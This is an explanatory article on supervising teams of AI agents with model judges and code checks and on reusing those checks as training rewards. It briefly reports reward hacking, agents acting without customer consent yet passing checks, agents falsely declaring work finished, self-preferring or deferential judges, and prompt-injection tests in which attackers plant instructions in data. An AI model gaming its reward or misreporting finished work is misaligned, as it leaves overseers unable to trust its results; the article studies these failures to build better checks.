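# Supervising teams of AI agents with model judges and code checks, and using the checks as training rewards

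## Agents, checks and rewards

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a web search or a database query and reading the results before it continues. Many systems now arrange agents in a hierarchy, in which an agent called the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) breaks the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine what they return, and when to stop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run sub-agents in parallel. The Chinese company Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 model.

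Nobody can supervise 4,000 steps by reading along, so developers use a second language model, a program, or both to check the work. They can also use these checks as rewards when training a model, and then any weakness in a check affects how the model learns to behave.

### A refund request

An online shop might hand its refund requests to a team of agents. A customer asks to return a water bottle and have the money refunded to her credit card. The orchestrator splits the job among three sub-agents. One looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to her and has arrived. Another calls the shop's return tool with the order number, the item and the card, and this call changes the database. A third drafts a reply, which the orchestrator checks against the other results and sends. The record of all the steps, tool calls and results is called a trajectory.

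The shop comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents. It is a mock retailer with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written set of rules. A single agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database, and a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, whose water bottle cost $54.04.

Yao and colleagues score each attempt with a verification function, a program that takes an output, or the state an agent leaves behind, and returns pass, fail or a score. Theirs compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the figure 54.04. The attempt earns 1 if both tests succeed and 0 otherwise. Because the designers wrote each task to have only one correct final database, the agent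 may take any route through the conversation to reach it. The program is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

A judge, which is a language model asked to assess another model's work, can check some of that. It often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that it applies one by one. For the refund, the rubric might include criteria that can't be checked from the final database, such as whether the customer clearly agreed before the database changed, whether the reply explained what happens next, and whether its tone was civil. The judge's verdict is also a language model's output and can be wrong. The term "verifier" covers judges, verification functions and combinations of the two.

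Automatic checking is most useful for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction*, place mathematics and programming in this group, since a simple test can grade work that only a strong model could produce. They put creative writing and policy-making at the other end, where a draft is easy to produce but takes expert judgment to assess reliably. When an agent handles a refund, the database changes are easy to check, but the conversation is harder.

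### One check, three uses

A shop can use a good check to stop a bad refund before it happens, choose training examples, and score a model's attempts during training.

To stop bad work, a check has to run before the tool does. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a structured record of everything the tools have returned and tests each database-changing call against it. Its twelve rules for the retail shop require, among other things, that the order belongs to the customer, that a return concerns a delivered order, and that the refund goes to a payment method already in the records. The program then lets the call through, sends it back to the agent with the rule it broke, or refuses it. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the record and checks together raised the share of retail tasks completed from 57.5% to 70.6%, and the share completed in all four attempts from 24.6% to 41.2%.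 But on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also change the records, the same model's success rate fell from 90.8% to 76.5%.

A gate of this kind enforces rules, but it cannot compare the database with a correct final state, because no one has specified that state for a real customer's request. In training, developers write the tasks themselves, so they can use both kinds of check.

Filtering is the simplest way to use a check in training. Developers let a model attempt many tasks, discard the attempts that fail, and fine-tune the model on the rest. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing database states. It runs a reference sequence of tool calls, records what changed, and keeps only the trajectories that make exactly the same changes. In the paper's example, the task is to update Alice's address. If the agent updates Bob's address instead, every tool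 call still succeeds, and if it updates both, it still satisfies a rubric that mentions only Alice. Comparing the whole state catches both mistakes.

Fei and colleagues then turn the same target into a reward. They divide the number of required changes the agent got right by the total number required plus a penalty for changes nobody asked for. Suppose the refund requires two changes, to the order's status and to the refund method. An agent that makes both but also overwrites one field of the delivery address scores 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. They add a format reward that makes up a tenth of the total. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.4% before training, 85.3% after fine-tuning on the filtered trajectories, and 91.2% after training with the reward. Trajectories that pass an exact check can still be poor training data. When the filtered set held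 only straightforward successes, the average dropped to 80.2%, and it recovered only once the set included tasks whose requirements emerged in stages.

Other groups use simpler versions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses the pass-or-fail database check from τ²-bench's retail tasks directly as the reward. In robotics, *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a test of a simulator's final state. The same test, which takes little compute, is used to grade benchmarks, produce training data and reward the robot's controller.

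A run-time gate can be reused in the same way. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, replayed an agent's own trajectories through the gate that guarded it, in tests where attackers had planted instructions in the data the agent read. Before training, 37.2% of trajectories contained a forbidden call. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories reduced this to 30.8%. Requiring that those trajectories also pass the gate reduced it only slightly further, to 28.8%, because most of them already passed. The figure fell to 10.3% when Yu also used trajectories that violated the policy as examples to avoid. The gate stayed on after training and intervened in 8.8% of trajectories, down from 39.2%. Overall task success held up, but in the run that Yu broke down by task type, success on travel tasks that required changing a record fell from 64.3% to zero.

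### Learning from a group of attempts

Filtering discards failed attempts, which Yu's result suggests carry much of the information. Reinforcement learning uses both successes and failures. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of probabilities, so the same request produces different attempts. During training, the model makes an attempt, a verifier scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This works without showing the model a correct solution. The model being trained is called the policy (not the shop's written returns policy), and one complete scored attempt is called a rollout.

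A score means little without a comparison. A pass on a refund that the policy nearly always handles well is no reason to change anything, whereas a pass on one that it nearly always botches is worth learning from. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its comparison from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each rollout *i* with reward r_i receives an advantage:

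A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The full method also has two terms that limit how far the policy moves in one update and how far it drifts from a reference model.

Suppose the policy attempts Mei Davis's refund eight times, each time on a fresh copy of the database, and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each pass is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, so the total upward push from the two passes equals the total downward push from the six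 failures.

| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer outcome gets the larger number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

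If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. Eight failures may differ greatly in quality, but the training program can't distinguish them if their rewards are identical. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass-or-fail rewards the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so the policy changes most when the group is evenly split and not at all when it is unanimous.

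Unanimous groups are common. If the policy passes a task with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This probability is under 1% for a task the policy passes half the time, and about 66% for one it passes one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick estimate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. These rollouts use computing time without producing an update, which is a strong reason to train on tasks the policy can sometimes do. A graded reward like that of Fei and colleagues can also help, because eight imperfect refunds may earn eight different scores.

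Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout is penalized because one sub-agent refunded the wrong card, training also makes the correct order lookup by another sub-agent less likely. Deciding which agent or step deserves the reward or blame is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the team grows.

### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Before checks of this kind became common, the reward usually came indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a neural network to predict which answer people will prefer, and the network's score becomes the reward. "Reward model" in the narrow sense means this network, but the term can also cover anything that supplies the reward, including the shop's database check. Preference networks suit qualities such as helpfulness, which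 no simple program can test, but training them takes a lot of human labelling, and their scores reflect the subjectivity of that labelling.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the alternative its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe kept the RLHF objective but replaced the preference network with a verification function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that earlier work on mathematics and code had used the idea. The first gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding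 a preference network's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier.

Verifiable rewards became widely used after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek combined them with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts per question and rewarding correct final answers and the required format. One version, R1-Zero, began this training without first being trained on worked examples, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models from the start of 2025 to that September might have drawn on R1 in some way.

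DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by satisfying the check without doing what the check was meant to test. It still needed them for general helpfulness and harmlessness. In the final stage of R1's training, it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had seen that longer use could lead to hacking.

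Programs also make mistakes, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort into two kinds in *Checking the Checkers*. A false positive is bad work that the verifier accepts, such as the return that went through without Mei Davis's consent. A false negative is good work that it rejects. A program that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the answer key reads "1/2", and a database comparison may fail a correct refund because the return's timestamp differs from the one in the reference.

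The harm an error does depends on how the verdict is used. At a gate, a false positive lets one bad refund through, and a false negative holds up a good one. In a filter, a false negative only wastes a usable example, while a false positive puts a bad one into the training set. When the verdict is a reward, a false positive makes the policy more likely to repeat the bad behaviour, so the next round of attempts may contain more of it. Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted to test. Gupta and Joshi describe a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, which is a true positive if only the answer matters and a false positive if the reasoning was supposed to be sound.

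## How an orchestrator supervises its sub-agents

In the refund example, the orchestrator plans the work, delegates it and checks the results before the shop replies to the customer. It then decides whether to accept each result, return it for repair, give the job to another sub-agent or stop. It makes most of these decisions after seeing only a small part of what its sub-agents did.

### One cycle, step by step

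The orchestrator plans with little more than the request, so it has to guess which parts of the job can proceed separately, and a bad guess wastes work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on several kinds of task, including crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a team with an orchestrator, one sub-agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third was needed, because the lookup is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

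Delegation fails when the instructions are too thin. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Anthropic's account of the research feature in its Claude assistant, says that a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. At first, the developers let the lead agent send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the shop, the instruction "process the return" would leave out the payment method, so a sub-agent could follow it and still pick the wrong card.

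An orchestrator may get no information from its sub-agents while they work. In the system Anthropic describes, the lead agent waits for a set of sub-agents to finish, so it can't redirect one that has started badly, and a single slow search holds up the rest.

What comes back can take several forms:

| What the orchestrator reads | In the refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | "Return issued, $54.04 to the credit card" | Anything the sub-agent left out or got wrong, such as the customer's missing confirmation |
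| The full trajectory | Every message, tool call and tool result | A detail buried in a long record, or a side effect that no tool reported |
| The changed state | The order and payment records after the call | How the sub-agent got there, and errors in records that nobody compares |

Research sub-agents normally return summaries because their purpose is to condense a large amount of reading. The weakness is that the agent under review writes the summary. For agents that change records, Anthropic recommends judging the final state of the records, as τ-bench does, and adding checkpoints when the job is long.

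An orchestrator has to look for errors in its sub-agents' work, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. *MAESTRO* also gave three additional judges the team's final response and the correct answer, and the judges could still disagree about what had caused a failure. An orchestrator can therefore correctly reject a result but send the repair to the wrong sub-agent.

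When an orchestrator returns work to the same sub-agent for repair, the sub-agent keeps its knowledge of the first attempt, along with any misunderstanding behind it. Reassigning the job to another sub-agent loses both. Agents can also stop too late or too early. Anthropic's early research agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes an agent that declares a security review finished after 35 of its 50 items. None of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

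### Ten sub-tasks and one retry

Suppose a job has ten sub-tasks and succeeds only if all ten come out right. If each comes out right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the job's chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Now add a check that catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry, which is also right 95% of the time. A sub-task ends well if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check catches it and the retry works:

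0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

For ten sub-tasks the figure is 0.988¹⁰ = 0.886, or about 89%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyzes the general case, assuming that errors are independent, the detection rate is constant and a single surviving error makes the result fail. Without a central check, a team handling *n* sub-tasks is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent handling one of them. In the example, the unchecked team is eight times as likely to fail as one agent with one sub-task (40% against 5%). The check and its retry reduce this to a little over twice as likely.

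Most of the remaining failures come from errors the check missed, so further retries add little. Even with unlimited retries, the job would succeed only 90% of the time. With a check that caught 95% of errors, it would succeed 95% of the time after a single retry.

Real checks also reject good work, and real errors are not independent. Each row below starts from the 89% case and changes the assumption named:

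| Assumption | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 80% of errors caught, one retry, no good work rejected | 89% |
| The check rejects 10% of good work, and the orchestrator uses the retry regardless | 84% |
| The check rejects 10% of good work, and the retry must pass it too | 74% |
| A retry is right only half the time | 74% |
| The check catches only 40% of errors | 73% |
| The plan itself is wrong one time in ten, and no check notices | 80% |

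If a check rejects 10% of good results, the expected number of retries rises from 0.4 to 1.35 per job. If the retry must also pass, a check that rejects more than about 16% of good work makes the job less likely to finish correctly than if there were no check. However, the orchestrator abandons some of the jobs that don't finish correctly, and abandoning a refund is usually better than paying the wrong card.

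Retries are less independent than assumed in the arithmetic. A sub-agent that misread the returns policy once will probably misread it again. The first attempt may also have changed something. According to Anthropic's documentation, a stalled sub-agent in Claude Code restarts from the same prompt with no record of its earlier attempt, but any files it changed stay changed. In the shop, a restarted sub-agent could similarly issue a return that had already gone through.

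The checking model may also share the worker's blind spots. Anthropic reports that Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if they also defer to one another more readily, they can catch a smaller share of those mistakes, even without colluding.

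Correlation between errors is not always harmful. If the whole 5% risk came from one shared cause, such as a database outage, all ten sub-tasks would succeed or fail together, and the job would succeed 95% of the time without any check. Correlation does harm when the same fault causes an error and keeps the check from catching it. For example, if the plan is wrong, a checker that compares each result with the plan will approve all ten results for following it, even though they do the wrong job.

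### Checking the plan or the execution

A mistake in a plan is easiest to fix before work starts, but a plan gives little evidence of how the work will go. *MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) measured how much it helps a judge to see the execution as well as the plan.

The Orchestrator is an 8-billion-parameter model that designs a team for each task, specifying the sub-agents, their roles and tools, and whose output goes to whom. A larger model, whose weights stay fixed during training, acts as the sub-agents. After the team has run, another 8-billion-parameter model, the Refiner, reads the task, the design, the trajectory and the final answer, but not the correct answer. It writes a diagnosis and either accepts the design or proposes a limited repair. The repair can add an agent, rewrite a role, add or remove a connection, switch a tool, or change how much reasoning an agent may do. A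 program applies the repair, rejecting any that would create a loop or cut off the final answer, and the team runs again on the same task.

Lin and colleagues train both models with GRPO. The Refiner's reward for a repair is the second run's score minus the first's. If the Refiner accepts the design instead, it gets 0.5 when the first answer was right and −0.5 when it was wrong. The Orchestrator gets the first run's score, minus 0.3 times any improvement from the repair. With scores of 0 and 1, a team that fails and then succeeds after repair gives the Refiner 1 and the Orchestrator −0.3. If a repair breaks a working team, the Refiner gets −1 and the Orchestrator still gets 1. The Orchestrator is therefore penalized for faults that a small change could have fixed, but not for the Refiner's mistakes.

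Across seven benchmarks, the Orchestrator's teams averaged 41.5% without the Refiner and 43.4% with it. The Refiner also added 3.5 to 5.9 points to teams designed by three other systems. But automatically designed teams don't always beat a single model. Five of the six competing systems averaged less than the 30.4% that a single model scored by answering several times and taking a vote.

Lin and colleagues then used the paired runs to train a judge. Because a single run can succeed by luck, they compared each task's total score over all runs before and after repair, and kept only tasks with a clear difference. That left 2,063 of 10,000 tasks, from which they drew 8,223 pairs labelled by which team did better. To test the judge, they had it choose one of sixteen candidate teams for each question and scored that team's answer. The test questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from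 several documents and had also supplied the training pairs, and from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark that the judge had not seen in training.

| Method of choosing the team | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Judging tokens, millions (HotpotQA / BrowseComp-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 53.0% | 7.7% | none |
| Majority vote over the answers | 55.5% | 11.9% | none |
| Trained judge, plan only | 57.5% | 11.3% | 2.3 / 3.2 |
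| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, plan only | 51.5% | 14.9% | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| Trained judge, with trajectories | 60.0% | 22.6% | 8.9 / 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, with trajectories | 60.0% | 20.8% | 8.9 / 12.5 |
| Perfect choice | 77.0% | 26.8% | none |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the trained judge did slightly worse than a simple vote when it saw only plans. When it read full trajectories, its score doubled, and it achieved 78% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. On HotpotQA it achieved only 29% of the possible gain, so it failed to choose many correct answers even with the full trajectories.

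A judge uses about four times as many tokens to compare trajectories as to compare plans, not counting the compute needed to produce the trajectories. An orchestrator can compare sixteen plans and run only the best one, but it has to run all sixteen teams before a judge can compare their trajectories.

### How far errors spread

If checking works, a team whose orchestrator examines each result should pass on fewer errors than a team that simply joins the results. Kim and colleagues tested this in 260 configurations of five agent arrangements, up to nine models and six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. In the independent arrangement, the sub-agents never communicate and the system joins their outputs. In the central arrangement, an orchestrator cross-checks the outputs before combining them.

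Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and central teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the trajectories. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed 53% of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as many. When Kim and colleagues count failed tasks instead, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

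| | Single agent | Independent team | Central team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% |
| Average number of turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Success on financial analysis | 34.9% | at least 54% | 63.1% |
| Success on Minecraft planning | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

On average, central checking recovered the performance lost by splitting the work, but the team did no better than a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally into company filings, news and operations, which sub-agents can research in parallel, whereas each step of a Minecraft plan depends on the one before.

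The amplification figures also did not predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination, so they are weak evidence that a central orchestrator makes a team four times as reliable. The breakdown by type of error is more useful. With central checking, the rate at which agents omitted information they needed fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2% to 8.3%, and the rate of contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. An orchestrator can notice a gap or a contradiction by comparing results, but it may have to redo a calculation to find a rounding error.

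Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks that a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models can do more of these tasks alone. If the pattern holds, teams will be less useful on these tasks, though they may still help on harder ones.

### Why teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an early large study, sorted the failures in 1,642 trajectories from seven agent frameworks into 14 types. The teams often had a verifier, but it made only superficial checks. Adding a check against the job's overall objective improved success by 15.6%. The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the study's failure frequencies are out of date.

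Newer models also verify results poorly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents conducting investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed trajectories and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Wrong approvals were more common in failed runs, but harder tasks may cause both, and half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a wrong approval. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what went wrong between agents in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Its recommendations include verifying results, checking the evidence behind them and keeping disagreements on record. It covers only failures, so it can't establish how often successful teams do the same things.

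Runs often go wrong because of the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four kinds of agent system and attributed most of them to the orchestrator and only 32.4% to the sub-agents. They suspected that the orchestrator's growing context was the cause. In their main experiment, an orchestrator directed seven sub-agents, and each sub-agent's output went into the text the orchestrator had to read before its next decision.

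To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues measured how unsure the orchestrator was about which sub-agent to call. If it gives sub-agent *i* probability p_i, its uncertainty is the entropy H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. This is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. They modelled its course over time *t* as:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes swings in uncertainty that fade as the team works out the task. The second grows as context accumulates, quickly at first and then more slowly, so uncertainty rises as much between steps 1 and 3 as between steps 3 and 7. H₀ is the uncertainty that is always present. The curve fitted the recorded runs, but a good fit doesn't prove that context caused the increase. Models that reason at length did well on isolated tasks but often failed as orchestrators, which Zhu and colleagues attribute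 to pressure on the context. The sub-agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the division of blame may differ with current models.

A stronger orchestrator may not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on a web-search benchmark, teams with strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator. The two findings are compatible if orchestrators fail mainly because they have to read too much.

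### Deployed hierarchies

In Anthropic's research feature, as the company described it in 2025, a model is in charge throughout. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context, because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. It starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, combines their findings and decides whether more research is needed. Once it has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

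The team also used far more computation. Anthropic's teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a related browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from searching more, which would fit Kim and colleagues' finding of no average gain when budgets were equal.

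Claude Code's newer "dynamic workflows" reduce how much the orchestrator has to read. With ordinary sub-agents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result enters a context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude begins a workflow by writing a program that starts the sub-agents and controls the loops and branches. Intermediate results stay in the program's variables, and only the final answer returns to Claude's context. A coded loop over fifty items also won't stop after thirty-five as if the work were done.

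The program can require each sub-agent to return data in a fixed format. If the output still doesn't fit after five attempts, the call fails with an error. The format check catches a missing field but not a false statement inside a valid one, so Anthropic suggests giving each sub-agent a separate verifier that uses a rubric to look for faults in its work. In the built-in research workflow, verifier agents cross-check claims and remove those that fail. If a verifier can't run, perhaps because of a rate limit, the workflow marks the claim as unverified in its report. Counting such claims as refuted would discard good work, and accepting them would let unchecked work through.

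Other developers have let a separate agent decide when the work is done. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project, for which they wrote over a million lines of code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note of the same title, summarises the structure Cursor settled on. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. Anthropic has built a smaller version for making applications, with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Its developer had to turn questions such as whether a design was good into specific criteria before the evaluator could grade designs reliably.

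## How language models judge other models' work

Developers make several choices that determine what a judge can assess, including how to turn "is this design good?" into specific criteria. Most judges are ordinary language models given a prompt containing the task, the answer or trajectory under review, the standard to apply and the verdict's format. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a software library that separates the standard from the format. The developer writes the standard as free text and restricts the verdict to a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or yes/no, so that the next program can read it. The prompt can also include evidence from code, such as test results.

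### Four kinds of verdict

| Format | What the judge reads | What it returns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One answer | A number on a scale | Answers of different quality often get the same number |
| Pairwise comparison | Two answers to the same task | The better one | The order of the answers can sway the choice |
| Comparison with a reference | One answer and a known correct one | Match or no match | Someone has to supply the reference |
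| Rubric | One answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Nothing outside the list counts |

The right format depends on what the verdict is for. The shop can use a pairwise comparison to pick the better of two draft replies, but not to decide whether either should go out, because the judge has to name a winner even if both promise to send the money to the wrong card. To stop a bad reply, the shop needs a score with a cut-off, a rubric, or a reference answer, which is rarely available outside training and testing.

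### Scoring with a rubric

A weighted rubric turns the verdicts on its items into one score:

S = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight. Suppose an agent writes to Mei Davis: "Hi Mei, your return is booked. We'll refund $54.04 to your credit card. Have a lovely day!"

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
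| States the correct amount | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Names the correct payment method | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains how to send the bottle back | 2 | No | 0 |
| Is polite | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The reply scores 8/10, or 0.8. A reply that explained how to send the bottle back but gave the wrong amount would score 0.6, even though the shop could not send that reply. The designer can avoid this by making the amount compulsory, so that getting it wrong sets the whole score to zero. Because the items are weighted, a wrong verdict by the judge on the amount changes the score by 0.4, while a wrong verdict on politeness changes it by 0.1. If the judge is right about each item nine times in ten and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time.

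A judge's accuracy depends on whether it sees the whole list at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the options using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good work a judge accepts and the share of bad work it rejects. A judge that approves everything therefore scores 50%.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
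| Whole rubric in one call, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One item per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One item per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The most accurate method is also the most expensive, because a ten-item rubric takes ten calls, each with its own written reasoning. Judges agree more when they use it. When three judges graded the same set of responses in one call without giving reasons, the average score ranged from 55% to 80% depending on the judge. When they graded one item per call and gave reasons first, it ranged from 62% to 74%. Even with this method, a developer who changed judges could mistake a difference of up to 12 points between them for a change in the agent.

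### Turning probabilities into a score

When a judge gives a whole-number score, most of the information behind the number disappears. Before it writes "5", the model has assigned a probability to every possible score, and those probabilities may differ between two answers that both get a 5. The VERDICT library could already combine them into a weighted sum, and Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, build a whole method of judging on the idea. They define the score of a trajectory τ on task x as:

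R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

The innermost sum multiplies each possible score, φ(v_g), by the probability the judge gives it. The other two average the result over C criteria and K repeated evaluations.

Suppose the judge uses a five-point scale and gives one trajectory a 60% chance of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3. Its expected score is 3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.5. A second trajectory gets 50% for a 5, 20% each for a 4 and a 3, and 10% for a 2, for an expected score of 4.1. A conventional judge would give both trajectories a 5, so they would tie.

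The prompt shows two trajectories side by side, and the judge scores each on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, so each is a single token whose probability the program can read. For coding tasks, the three criteria are whether the trajectory meets the specification, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of errors.

Kwok and colleagues illustrate the effect with two attempts to speed up a database query. One attempt checked its new query against the original on the real database, and the other tested it only on a database it had made up. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times:

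| Scoring method | Correct attempt ranked higher | Tie | Wrong attempt ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The improvement is smaller than the first column suggests. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have put the correct attempt first about 56 times in total. The expected score also ranked the wrong attempt higher 23 times, which the whole-number judge never did. Across many tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons. The expected score put the successful attempt ahead 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. Splitting the standard into three criteria also helped. Accuracy was 78.3% with all three and between 75.2% and 76.4% with any one alone.

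Kwok and colleagues used the method to choose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. Picking from five attempts raised this to 86.5%, and always picking the best attempt would have reached 92.1%, so the judge achieved 38% of the possible gain. On software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%, 1.4 points more than the best model alone. On a medical-records benchmark, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.3%. The largest improvement was in comparing videos of robots at work, where the same vision model picked the better video 87.4% of the time with this method and 70.8% with whole-number scores.

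With three criteria and eight repeats, each comparison takes 24 model calls, so comparing every pair among 20 attempts would take 4,560. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a short tournament. They first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare all the attempts with a few leaders. With three leaders, the whole tournament takes 1,776 calls.

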